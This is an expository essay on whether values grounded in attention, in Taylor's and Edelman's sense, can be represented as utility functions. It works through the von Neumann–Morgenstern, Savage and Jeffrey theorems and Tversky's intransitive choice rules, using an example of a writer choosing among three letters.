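# Whether attention-based human values can be represented as utility functions

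## What are attention-based values, and what would it mean to represent them?

An attention-based value is a criterion that a person attends to when she chooses because she thinks attending to it is part of living well, not only because it gets her something else. For example, someone who values honesty in this way may notice that honest people keep their friends, but she looks for the honest thing to say because she thinks doing so is part of being a friend. The idea comes from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who wrote about it in the 1970s and called it strong evaluation. Joe Edelman and his collaborators have since defined it precisely enough to use in interviews.

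Economists and decision theorists usually describe a chooser instead with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. In this description, she picks whatever leads to the highest number, or to the highest average when she is unsure of the outcome. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this description fits anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions.

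Taylor regarded the two pictures as rivals, but some of the people who took up his idea do not. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) write in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the philosophers Ruth Chang and Isaac Levi have already shown how one could calculate preferences from values of this sort. If they are right, it may take only a few more steps to get from the criteria people attend to to a utility function.

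### Strong evaluation

Taylor set out his view in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) and Taylor later revised as "What Is Human Agency?". He starts from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker may want her craving not to move her to smoke. Taylor then distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires. In weak evaluation, a person asks which desires to satisfy and in what order, and her wanting something is enough to make it count as good. In strong evaluation, she also judges the desires themselves as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, profound or superficial. She may want something badly and still think less of herself for wanting it, so wanting it is not enough to make it good.

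Taylor calls someone who only compares how much she wants each option a simple weigher. His example is someone who is hungry but would also like to swim. She could eat now, or put off lunch and have both. She can work out the consequences and overrule her immediate hunger, but she has no language for why the better option is better, only a feel for which one draws her more.

The difference shows in why options conflict. If someone can't have both an early lunch and a swim, the conflict is circumstantial. A different timetable would allow both, and she can know what is good about eating without ever having swum. By contrast, a person who resists the temptation to do something cowardly does so because the act is base, not because it would use up her afternoon or rule out some other pleasure. One could still call this an incompatibility, since she wants to lead a courageous life and the act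 would spoil it. But no change of timetable would let her have both, because a courageous life consists partly in withstanding such impulses. Taylor says that anyone who fails to see this doesn't know what "courage" means.

He concludes that the terms of strong evaluation work by contrast, somewhat as colour words do. To say what is good about a brave act, one has to mention the cowardly alternative that the person rejected. This is already a little awkward for a theory that scores options one at a time, since part of what makes the act good seems to lie in what else the person could have done.

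### The complaint against a single calculus

Six years later Taylor broadened the point into a criticism of a whole style of moral theory. In "The Diversity of Goods", his chapter in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he argues that people recognize several kinds of goods. They care about happiness, and they think that everyone counts morally in the same way. They also hold higher aims, such as integrity, charity or liberation, which differ greatly from each other and often conflict with the other goods. He says that comforting the dying in Calcutta may not be the most useful thing one could do there, but that from another standpoint the dying are in an extremity that makes the calculation irrelevant. In his view, procedures that reduce everything to one consideration, including rational choice theory, look exact only by "leaving out all that they cannot calculate".

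Taylor asserts this more than he proves it. His main target is utilitarianism, which reduces all goods to a single quantity and adds it up. A utility function in the modern sense need not measure any such quantity, since its numbers can simply record a ranking. Taylor grants that people need some ranking, because each person has to meet all these demands in one life and so must prioritize them. But he doubts that people ever definitively arrive at a single coherent order of goods, though they keep trying to define one. His essay therefore leaves room for a utility function if the order a person does reach is complete enough to be represented by one. Whether it is complete enough still needs to be worked out.

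Sen and Williams say in their introduction that it begs a large question to assume that a rational agent must submit all her decisions to one criterion. In their view, anyone who assumes this has to show why the agent should not go on using several principles that are, to some degree, incommensurable.

Taylor has a separate objection to judging acts purely by their effects. A person with integrity cares whether her words express what is important to her, even if the effects would be the same either way. The obvious reply is to count "she said what she meant" as part of the outcome. Whether a utility function can represent her concern depends largely on whether that reply is legitimate.

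### Do people choose like this?

Taylor claims that strong evaluation is essential to being a person in the full sense. Owen Flanagan disputed this in 1996, in an exchange that *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) reconstructs. Flanagan points out that ordinary people often act on their desires without assessing them. When they do assess their motives, they often do so in non-ethical terms, and even people who reflect a lot on ethics plan their holidays as a savvy weigher of options would. Some people hardly engage in strong evaluation at all. Taylor's wording makes the objection stronger, because he credits the strong evaluator with a vocabulary of worth for explaining why one option is higher, and many decent people don't have one to hand. Flanagan also doesn't think it helps to broaden the notion to cover anyone who ranks her desires as better and worse, since it would then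 include a snob convinced of the superiority of her dress sense.

Taylor's defenders have answers to most of these objections. Ruth Abbey notes that Taylor never said every choice involves strong evaluation. Nicholas Smith notes that moral principles are only one dimension of strong value, so the holiday planner, and perhaps the snob, can hold strong values that aren't moral. Laitinen answers the objection about articulacy in *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity* by allowing that strong evaluations may be implicit and more or less articulate. Someone who can't explain what is wrong with flattering a friend may still refuse to do it, and feel ashamed if she gives in.

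Meijer adds that Taylor invented the simple weigher to show what such a person would lack, not to describe a type of person one might meet. But if nobody could be a simple weigher, it is hard to see what observation would count against the claim that everyone evaluates strongly. The question about utility functions still arises if only some people sometimes choose by criteria they hold to be higher, and none of Flanagan's examples count against that.

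Laitinen also makes the gap between Taylor and the decision theorists look smaller. He analyses strong evaluations as stable preferences grounded in the worth of the options. If he is right, they are already the kind of input a representation theorem takes. He thinks Taylor distinguished them too sharply from weak evaluations. One of Taylor's examples of a weak choice is between an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south, but exhilaration and relaxation are real values, if small ones. In such cases, strong and weak evaluations differ in degree.

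### From worth to attention

Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, reaches a similar view from economics. He criticizes revealed preference, the practice of inferring what is good for people from what they choose. He gives the example of making a witty remark among colleagues. When he speaks, he chooses one quip over another, or over silence. But he regards his earlier choice to focus on finding witty things to say as much bigger, because it gave him the quips to choose from. He calls a settled habit of attending to something in a certain kind of situation an attentional policy. These policies compete because attention is scarce. Someone who is trying to think of witty things to say isn't, at that moment, noticing how others react to each of his words.

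Many attentional policies have nothing to do with values. Edelman watches the road when he drives because he doesn't want to crash. In another of his examples, a man speaks carefully at work because his boss fires people who speak imprecisely. Both policies rest on what Edelman calls instrumental judgements, which are made by adding up expected costs and benefits.

Edelman's contrasting case is a man who decides to be more honest with his friends. He opens up to one of them about a struggle, and afterwards the friendship feels closer, he finds it easier to know what to say, and the friend is unexpectedly helpful. These are benefits too, but the man takes them as evidence for a larger claim, that honesty is part of what a good friendship is. Edelman calls this a constitutive judgement. He proposes to call the policies that people adopt through such judgements their values, and he identifies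 them with a short series of interview questions.

One of his arguments for the distinction fits poorly with it. He says constitutive judgements save effort, because a person who has settled once that honesty goes with friendship needn't recalculate every time she meets a friend. That is surely true, but people adopt efficient shortcuts for their results, so an economist could accept the point without conceding anything.

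Edelman also wants to keep a preference relation, but to restrict it so that only the choices that express a person's values count.

In the later paper, Klingefjord and colleagues needed a definition of values that they could put to 500 Americans. They assembled the answers into a map of which values people judge wiser than others, as a target for training AI systems. They start with a definition they credit to Taylor, that values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, when choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend, you might look for one that is open and affords the intimacy you value. Only intimacy counts as a value, because whether the restaurant is open has no bearing on anything you cherish. They then make the definition more precise. An attentional policy is now a criterion that a person pays attention to when choosing, and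 it is constitutive if she considers attending to it part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in a shared context. "Honesty" on its own is too vague to be a value, since different people attend to different things under that name.

The formula differs slightly from Taylor's. For one thing, his contrast isn't between what people want as a means and what they want for its own sake. The hungry swimmer wants the pleasure of her lunch for its own sake, but Taylor still classes her choice as weak evaluation. The later definition comes closer to his by also requiring that the criterion connect with something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish".

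The other, more important departure is that Taylor discusses the worth of desires, while Klingefjord and colleagues discuss criteria applied to options. Whether a restaurant is suited to intimacy doesn't depend on why someone books a table there. For Taylor, the motive is part of the good itself, because aspiring to integrity or charity includes aspiring to have certain motives win out in oneself. The contrast isn't absolute, since Meijer counts actions, characters and styles of life, as well as desires, among the things people evaluate strongly. It still matters for utility functions, because motives are harder to score than options.

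### Three letters

A writer has read a friend's manuscript and owes him her comments. She has drafted three letters and will send one. Under honesty she attends to whether the letter would leave him with a false impression of the manuscript. Under kindness she attends to whether he could read it without feeling belittled. She regards attending to both as part of being a friend to him, so both are values in the sense above. This is how the letters do, with 3 the best score:

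| Letter | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3 | 1 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 |
| Gentle | 1 | 3 |

The scores show how honest and how kind each letter is, but they don't yet determine how much a point of honesty is worth relative to a point of kindness.

In Taylor's terms, the two criteria conflict here only because of circumstances, since a better writer might have found a fourth letter that scored 3 on both. If she were instead drawn to Gentle because she feared her friend's temper, and despised herself for that fear, the table would be the same. But she would then be struggling against an impulse she judges base, and a better draft wouldn't make giving in to it less cowardly.

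Decision theorists would describe her situation with four terms. Her *menu* is the set of options available to her, in this case Blunt, Balanced and Gentle. An *outcome* is what a choice leads to, in as much detail as the theory allows: "he receives Blunt", say, or "he receives Blunt, sulks for a week and rewrites the second chapter". A *preference relation* ranks options or outcomes in pairs, by whether this one is at least as good as that one. Suppose that she puts Balanced above Blunt and Blunt above Gentle. A *utility function* u then gives each letter a number that respects the ranking:

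u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y.

Giving Balanced 2, Blunt 1 and Gentle 0 does the job. So does giving them 100, 7 and −3. The numbers carry the order and nothing else, and in particular they don't measure how pleased she will be. (Once chances enter, and she has to compare a sure thing with a gamble, the gaps between the numbers begin to matter as well.)

It is tempting to assume that her utility must be a weighted total of the two scores. Let honesty have weight w, between 0 and 1, and kindness the remaining 1 − w. The totals are

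- Blunt: 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w
- Balanced: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2
- Gentle: w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

Blunt wins if w is above one half, Gentle wins if it is below, and all three tie at exactly one half. No weighting puts Balanced alone at the top, but a writer who prefers Balanced still has a utility function, as the numbers 2, 1 and 0 have shown. Multiplying each option's two scores would also put Balanced first, with 4 against 3 for each of the others. The objection that values don't reduce to a single scale is therefore ambiguous. Someone who makes it may mean that no fixed exchange rate holds between honesty and kindness, which could easily be true of a person whose preferences fit a utility function.

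A utility function could not represent her preferences if they did not form a single ranking. For example, she might prefer Blunt to Balanced while Gentle was available, but Balanced to Blunt once she had torn Gentle up. Her preferences might also be circular, or she might find neither of two letters better and yet deny that they are equally good.

### Three questions about representation

Whether a utility function can represent the writer's values is really several questions, and the answers may come apart.

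1. Does some utility function fit her choices?
2. Does it describe how she chooses?
3. Does it keep what matters about the value?

Whether a utility function fits a person depends only on what she picks, or would pick, across all the menus and gambles she might face. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's give conditions for this kind of fit, and they require no assumptions about what goes on in her head when she chooses.

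Two people can make the same choices but arrive at them differently. One writer might send Balanced because she looked for the letter with no serious failing on either count. Another might set out to be honest and keep softening the draft until she could bear to post it. If their choices agree everywhere, the same utility function fits them both. Edelman gives the example of Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because, she says, nothing else will feed her children, and also because she believes in taking responsibility for her family. He would expect her to have found a wide variety of ways to take responsibility if that was what she was searching for, and a narrower list of options if she was searching for any job that paid. She takes the same job in both cases, so one has to ask about her search to tell them apart.

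The best case for the last question is one of Taylor's own, from the essay that Watson reprinted. A man struggling to stop eating cake sees the struggle as one between dignity and degradation, until somebody persuades him that it is only a matter of cholesterol, fitness and getting the most satisfaction overall. He is trying to stop both before and after the conversation, but Taylor insists that the desire has become a different kind of motivation because the man no longer understands it as a search for self-respect. If his choices don't change either, one utility function would fit him throughout and would not record the change in his motivation. A decision theorist can fairly answer that nobody designed utility functions to record such things, but that answer concedes Taylor's point that the man's motivation has changed.

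## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem prove?

The numbers 2, 1 and 0 fit the writer's ranking of her three letters, and so do 100, 7 and −3. Either set works as long as she controls which letter her friend gets. For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents a ranking exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that any two options can be compared, with ties allowed. Transitive means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

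The choice of numbers matters once chance is involved. Suppose that if she tries to attach Balanced to an email, there is an even chance that the program attaches Gentle instead. If she pastes Blunt into the message, her friend certainly gets Blunt. With the numbers 2, 1 and 0 for Balanced, Blunt and Gentle, the gamble averages 1 and ties with Blunt. With 100, 7 and −3, it averages 48.5, far more than Blunt's 7. Her ranking of the letters fits both sets of numbers, so it doesn't determine whether she should take the gamble or paste Blunt.

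Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by starting from a ranking of the gambles as well as the prizes.

### The four conditions

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Write A ≽ B when A is at least as good as B for the person in question, A ≻ B when it is better, and A ~ B when the two are exactly as good as each other. The theorem has four conditions:

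| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | She ranks any two lotteries, or ties them exactly. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Her ranking has no loops. |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | Some mixture of the best and the worst beats the middle one, and some mixture loses to it. |
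| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. |

Continuity rules out differences so large that no odds could offset them. Airiau and Grandi, in *Uncertainty & Decision*, illustrate it with €10 million, €9 million and nothing. Someone who meets the condition would give up a guaranteed €9 million for a good enough chance of €10 million, but not for a poor one. In the writer's case, there must be some level of reliability at which the writer would rather have an email program try to send Balanced, and risk its sending Gentle, than be certain of sending Blunt. The condition sounds more demanding when the worst outcome is death, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, people who say they would never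 risk their lives for ten dollars will cross a road, at some risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Independence is easiest to see with a coin. Suppose the writer prefers Blunt to Gentle. Someone now offers her two arrangements. If the coin lands tails, Balanced goes out under either arrangement. If it lands heads, Blunt goes out under one and Gentle under the other. Independence requires her to prefer the arrangement with Blunt. The thought behind it is that her friend will only ever receive one letter, so the Balanced he would have received on tails can't make Blunt any better or worse on heads. (It is still the condition that people most famously violate.)

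The words "exactly when" matter because the encyclopedia's version of independence, which requires only that mixing never reverses a ranking, is slightly too weak if taken literally. If Balanced and Gentle were the only letters, the writer might consider any chance of Balanced, however slim, as good as Balanced for certain. Her preferences would meet this weaker condition and the other three, but no weighted average could represent them, because an average has to rise with the chance of the better letter.

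### What follows from them

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem is that a person's preferences over these lotteries meet the four conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L), the expected utility of L, is the sum of p(x) · u(x) over its outcomes x. If u and u′ both represent her in this way, then u′ = a·u + b for some a above 0 and some b. The choice of zero and the choice of unit are free, and everything else about the function is fixed.

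The proof has three parts, which Peterson treats separately in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*: that such a function exists if the conditions hold, that it is unique in the sense just described, and that anyone whom such a function represents must meet the conditions. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people do dispute whether anyone meets the conditions, or ought to.

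### How the proof works

The existence part is the interesting one, and the three letters are enough to show how it goes.

The proof starts by fixing the writer's best outcome, Balanced, and her worst, Gentle, and setting u(Balanced) = 1 and u(Gentle) = 0. If she didn't care which letter went out, every letter could have the same number and there would be nothing more to prove.

Among lotteries that involve only these two letters, independence implies that she prefers a higher chance of Balanced. For example, one lottery might give a 0.6 chance of Balanced and another a 0.5 chance, with Gentle making up the rest in each case. The two lotteries share a 0.5 chance of Balanced and a 0.4 chance of Gentle. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, which goes to Balanced in the first and to Gentle in the second. Since she prefers Balanced to Gentle, she must prefer the first lottery.

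Next, find the mixture of Balanced and Gentle that is exactly as good as Blunt. Imagine sliding the chance of Balanced up from 0 to 1. At the bottom the mixture is worse than Blunt and at the top it is better, so somewhere the ranking changes over. Could the mixture at the changeover point still be better than Blunt? If it were, continuity would let one add a little more Gentle and still have something better than Blunt, so the changeover would have come earlier. The same reasoning shows that it can't be worse. By completeness, then, it is exactly as good. Suppose that for this writer it comes at a 0.6 chance of Balanced and a 0.4 chance of Gentle:

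Blunt ~ 0.6 Balanced + 0.4 Gentle.

Her utility for Blunt is simply that probability, so u(Blunt) = 0.6.

Any lottery over the three letters now reduces to one over Balanced and Gentle. Take a lottery with a 0.5 chance of Blunt, a 0.4 chance of Balanced and a 0.1 chance of Gentle. Independence allows one to replace Blunt with the mixture that is exactly as good. The half chance of Blunt then becomes a 0.3 chance of Balanced and a 0.2 chance of Gentle. Adding these to the chances already there leaves a 0.7 chance of Balanced and a 0.3 chance of Gentle. The expected utility of the original lottery is also

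0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7.

This is not a coincidence, because the same substitution works with letters in place of numbers, as in lecture slides from Columbia University. A lottery with a 0.25 chance of b and a 0.75 chance of c is exactly as good as one that gives the best prize with probability 0.25u(b) + 0.75u(c), which is the first lottery's expected utility.

Because she prefers a higher chance of Balanced, she ranks all lotteries by these sums. Blunt scores 0.6 and an even chance of the other two scores 0.5, so she should paste Blunt into the message instead of relying on her email program.

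The proof doesn't assume that Taylor multiplies values by chances. The utilities are themselves probabilities of getting Balanced, so averaging them is just the ordinary way to work out a combined probability. Because the proof assumes independence, it doesn't need an assumption about how she calculates.

The slides' approach assumes a best and a worst prize, which any finite set of outcomes has. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare first prove the result under that assumption and then without it.

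### What the numbers mean

Setting Balanced at 1 and Gentle at 0 was arbitrary. On a scale from 5 to 10, Blunt would be at 8, which is still three-fifths of the way up. But neither set of numbers at the start of this section works now, because both keep the order of the letters but misrepresent her attitude to gambles. On the scale 2, 1, 0, Blunt is exactly halfway up and ties with the even gamble. On 100, 7, −3, it is less than a tenth of the way up.

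Lecture notes from Ohio State University compare utility with temperature. Fixing the values of two outcomes fixes all the others, just as fixing the values for freezing and boiling sets the scale on a thermometer. Comparisons between gaps are also meaningful. The gap between Gentle and Blunt (0.6) is larger than the gap between Blunt and Balanced (0.4), which means that she prefers Blunt for certain to an even chance of Gentle or Balanced.

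The gaps between the utilities don't establish how much more one letter would trouble her than another. Gentle is 1 below Balanced and Blunt is only 0.4 below it. Blunt's utility of 0.6 could arise because sending Gentle would trouble her two and a half times as much as sending Blunt, or because she dislikes leaving things to chance and so needs better odds before she gives up a certain letter for a gamble. The numbers also don't show how good any of the letters is in absolute terms. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of two people who rank the same holidays alike and would accept the same gambles among them, although one finds the best holiday a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot. Similarly, a second writer could have the same preferences over every lottery as the first and yet dread sending any of the letters.

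### Savage: probabilities from preferences

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, each lottery comes with known probabilities, as in a casino. The writer isn't given any probabilities for how her friend will take Blunt, which depends on his state of mind.

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), deals with this by deriving the probabilities from preferences too. He distinguishes *states*, which are ways the world might be that the person can't control, from outcomes. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. Savage infers what someone believes from how she would bet. Suppose the writer can bet a bottle of wine either on her friend being in good spirits or on his being in low spirits. If she would rather bet on good spirits, then by Savage's definition she thinks good spirits more likely.

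For this to work, her preferences over acts have to meet six conditions. She ranks all acts completely and transitively. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, she ignores those states in comparing them. This is called the sure-thing principle, and it is the counterpart of independence. An outcome is as good in one state as in another. Which event she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. She prefers at least one act to another. And the states divide finely enough that, when she prefers one act to another, any outcome, however terrible, could replace the better act's outcomes in some small set of states without changing her preference. Savage proved that if she meets these conditions, she maximises expected utility for exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

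That is a lot to derive from preferences alone, but it requires a great many preferences. Suppose the recipient might take each of the three letters well or badly. That makes eight states, one for each combination, and six outcomes, such as "he takes Blunt badly". Savage counts every way of assigning outcomes to states as an act, so there are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 acts, of which the writer can perform three. Many of the others make no sense, such as one that yields "he takes Blunt badly" even in the states in which he takes Blunt well. Savage's last condition also requires far more than eight states, because the writer must be able to keep dividing them, say by the results of further coin tosses.

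According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected to constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. If the outcome is total bliss for everyone, for example, it is doubtful that any act would bring it about even in states in which a meteor wipes out the human race. Gaifman and Liu reduced the problem somewhat in 2018 by showing that two constant acts are enough for essentially the same result, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

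### Bolker and Jeffrey: propositions in place of outcomes

Richard Jeffrey dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes altogether. In his theory, which draws on a theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s, everything a person has preferences about is a proposition, and every proposition has both a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p could be true:

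Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

For example, "I send Blunt" could be true because she sends it and her friend is grateful, or because she sends it and he is hurt. If these have desirabilities 10 and −10, and she thinks gratitude has a probability of 0.7 given that she sends it, then sending Blunt has a desirability of 7 − 3 = 4. She only has to rank propositions she thinks possible, which excludes the nonsensical acts.

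Bolker's theorem keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity and adds two conditions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that "p or q", where p and q can't both be true, is never better than both or worse than both. Impartiality tests whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose someone finds p and q equally good, and also "p or r" and "q or r", for some r that is better or worse than p and q. That should happen only if p and q are equally likely, so "p or r" and "q or r" should remain equally good when any other such proposition replaces r. Jeffrey admitted of this condition, "The axiom is there because we need it". The theorem also requires propositions that one can keep dividing indefinitely, much like Savage's states.

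The result is less precise than Savage's. More than one pair of probability and desirability functions can fit the same preferences, and two such pairs may differ on which of two propositions is more likely. James Joyce showed that starting from a separate ranking of propositions by likelihood can restore uniqueness. He thinks we shouldn't expect preferences alone to determine what someone believes.

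Jeffrey's theory seems to suit attention-based values better than Savage's. "I send Blunt because I looked for the honest letter" is a proposition, and the writer can rank it above "I send Blunt because I am cross with him". In Savage's theory, the reason would have to be part of the outcome, and there would have to be acts that deliver that outcome in every state. But Jeffrey's theory also assigns probabilities to the writer's own acts. Isaac Levi, one of the two philosophers on whom Klingefjord and colleagues rely, objects that someone who is still freely deciding whether to do something shouldn't assign a probability to doing it.

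### Assumptions not on the list

Some of what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs isn't among its four conditions, because it comes in with the setting.

The outcomes and their descriptions are fixed before the person ranks anything. If an outcome is described as "he receives Gentle", a Gentle sent out of kindness and a Gentle sent out of fear count as the same outcome and get the same number. A decision theorist can describe them more finely. The Stanford encyclopedia notes that the fact that an act involves lying can be part of every outcome of that act, so expected utility can also apply to people who care about more than effects. But the four conditions don't determine which descriptions to use, so someone has to choose them first.

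The relation A ≽ B also compares two lotteries without reference to what else is on the menu. If a person's preferences form one such relation, she picks the highest-ranked option from any menu, and tearing up a letter she wasn't going to send can't alter her choice. John Broome defends something like this. He holds that the desirability of a fully specified option should not vary with the options one compares it with, and that if the context changes how a person sees an option, the change belongs in the option's description. Taylor's remark that the good of a brave act lies partly in the cowardly alternative gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

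Finally, the writer has to rank every lottery over her letters, though there are infinitely many and she will face almost none of them. Even the figure of 0.6 depends on a comparison that few people ever make, and it has to be exact, since at 0.61 she would prefer the mixture and at 0.59 she would prefer Blunt. It isn't obvious that any exact number is hers. An economist who takes preferences to be dispositions to choose can reply that she would pick something if forced, but a forced pick needn't express a considered judgement.

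The theorem also assumes that only the final probabilities matter, so a compound lottery is as good as the simple lottery it reduces to. But how the chances arise might matter to someone with attention-based values. If somebody suggests that the writer roll a die to choose between Balanced and Gentle, she may refuse even if she would be content with either letter, because choosing by die roll means no longer attending to what her friend needs. An unreliable email program raises this difficulty less sharply, since she still chooses a letter and chance comes in afterwards. The theorem treats the die and the email program as the same lottery if they give the same probabilities.

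### From preferences to numbers

Suppose all of this is in order and the writer meets the four conditions. She then prefers Blunt to the even gamble, and Blunt's number, 0.6, is higher than the gamble's, 0.5. The proof constructs these numbers from her preferences. It assigns Blunt 0.6 because she was already indifferent between Blunt and a 0.6 chance of Balanced, so the higher number is not her reason for preferring Blunt.

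The theorem proves only that anyone who meets its conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. People often take it to show that a rational person does maximise expected utility, but that argument needs two more premises, according to the encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, which follows Lyle Zynda. The first is that the conditions are requirements of rationality. The second, which the entry calls the Reality Condition, is that anyone who can be described in this way really does have those utilities and prefers acts because of them, or at least in line with them. Jean Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg all object that having a representation of this kind is not the same as having the attitudes it contains.

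A small calculation shows why they have a point. Another rule gives Gentle 1, Balanced 2, and Blunt 2 to the power 0.6, which is about 1.52. It scores a lottery by raising each letter's number to the power of that letter's probability and multiplying the results. An even chance of Balanced and Gentle scores √2, or about 1.41, which is again less than Blunt. A lottery's score is always 2 to the power of its expected utility, so this rule ranks every lottery exactly as the writer's expected utility does. We can't tell from her preferences whether she is averaging one set of numbers or multiplying another, and she is probably doing neither.

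The notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accept, in discussing Savage's theorem, that some other form might match a person's psychology better. They add that inference to the best explanation seems to favour expected utility as the account of the beliefs and desires behind her preferences. That may be right when the only rivals rearrange the same numbers, as the multiplying rule does. It is much less convincing when the rival explanation is that she looked for a letter that would neither mislead her friend nor belittle him. That aim explains why Balanced ranked first, while the utility of 1 only records that it did. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory concedes that expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe a person's reasons for her preferences.

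None of this counts against representing her values with a utility function. The theorem doesn't restrict where preferences come from, so they could come from strong evaluation as easily as from appetite. For the same reason, it doesn't show how to turn her scores for honesty and kindness into a ranking of the letters. The ranking Balanced, Blunt, Gentle was assumed. If the way she attends to the two criteria yields different rankings on different menus, or no ranking at all, the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a single ranking.

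## Does choosing by attended criteria produce a single ranking?

Attention can determine which options a person considers, as when an online shopper never looks past the first page of results. It can also determine which criteria the person uses to judge those options. The writer has read all three of her letters several times and isn't overlooking any of them, so if her choices don't fit a single ranking, the reason must be how she uses honesty and kindness as criteria.

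Her choices between letters fit a single ranking if she attends to both criteria every time and trades them off at a fixed rate, because the weighted totals are then a utility function. This would still hold if she wrote ten more letters or added a third criterion. The rate doesn't have to be fixed, because any rule that scores each letter on its own features and picks the highest score produces a single ranking.

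### A cycle among the letters

Suppose instead that she puts honesty before kindness but ignores small differences in honesty. If two letters differ by at least 2 points in honesty, she sends the more honest one. Otherwise she sends the kinder one.

| Choice | Gap in honesty | Deciding criterion | She sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt or Balanced | 1 | Kindness | Balanced |
| Balanced or Gentle | 1 | Kindness | Gentle |
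| Blunt or Gentle | 2 | Honesty | Blunt |

She now prefers Balanced to Blunt, Blunt to Gentle, and Gentle to Balanced. No utility function fits these preferences, because Balanced would need a higher number than Blunt, Blunt a higher one than Gentle, and Gentle a higher one than Balanced. Manzini and Mariotti point out in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007) that in any cycle, whichever option is proposed as the best, the person prefers another.

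The psychologist Amos Tversky used a rule of this form to look for cycles in people's choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he calls it a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because one criterion takes precedence, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary, and it is a semiorder because small differences on that criterion are ignored. In his example, an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence scores aren't perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer hires the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer hires the more experienced one.

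The cycle arises because the writer measures each letter's honesty against the other letter's and not against a fixed standard. Gentle is close enough to Balanced in honesty to win on kindness, but too far below Blunt. Neither giving priority to honesty nor using a threshold is enough to cause a cycle. If any difference in honesty decided her choice, she would rank the letters Blunt, Balanced, Gentle. If she instead never sent a letter that scored below 2 for honesty unless she had nothing else, and otherwise sent the kindest, she would rank them Balanced, Blunt, Gentle, which is the ranking she had before.

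Such a rule may express a value, or it may only be a way of coping with poor information. The employer uses a threshold because the test is unreliable, and a better test would remove the need for it. The writer may have a similar reason if she can't tell exactly how misleading each letter is. But she may also think that friends allow each other small evasions, and that being a good friend partly means not being too strict about them. In that case more information wouldn't change her rule, because the threshold is part of what she values.

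### Comparing one criterion at a time

The writer's rule ignores honesty in two of the three comparisons, but Tversky showed that cycles can arise even when every criterion counts in every comparison. They can arise when a person compares the options one criterion at a time instead of scoring each option separately.

In the second method, she takes the gap between two options on each criterion, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. With two criteria, she prefers x to y when

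φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) > 0,

where x₁ and x₂ are x's scores, and φ₁ and φ₂ convert gaps into advantages. A gap in the other direction counts for the same amount with the sign reversed.

Suppose the writer thinks that one serious deception is worse than two slight ones, so she counts a gap in honesty as its square and a gap in kindness as one and a half times its size. Balanced is 1 point less honest than Blunt and 1 point kinder, so Balanced wins by −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Gentle beats Balanced by the same amount. But Blunt is 2 points more honest than Gentle and 2 points less kind, so Blunt beats Gentle by 4 − 3 = 1. This is the same cycle as before, although she considered both criteria in every comparison.

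Tversky proved that the conditions for comparisons of this kind to be transitive depend on the number of criteria. With one criterion, they are always transitive. With two, they are transitive if φ₁ and φ₂ are the same curve apart from a change of units. For example, if the writer squared the gaps in both honesty and kindness, the larger gap would always win, just as it would without the squaring. With three or more criteria, every φ must be linear, which means that a gap twice as large always counts exactly twice as much. Adding up the gaps then gives the same result as comparing total scores. In every other case, some of the possible options form a cycle, though the few that someone actually faces may not.

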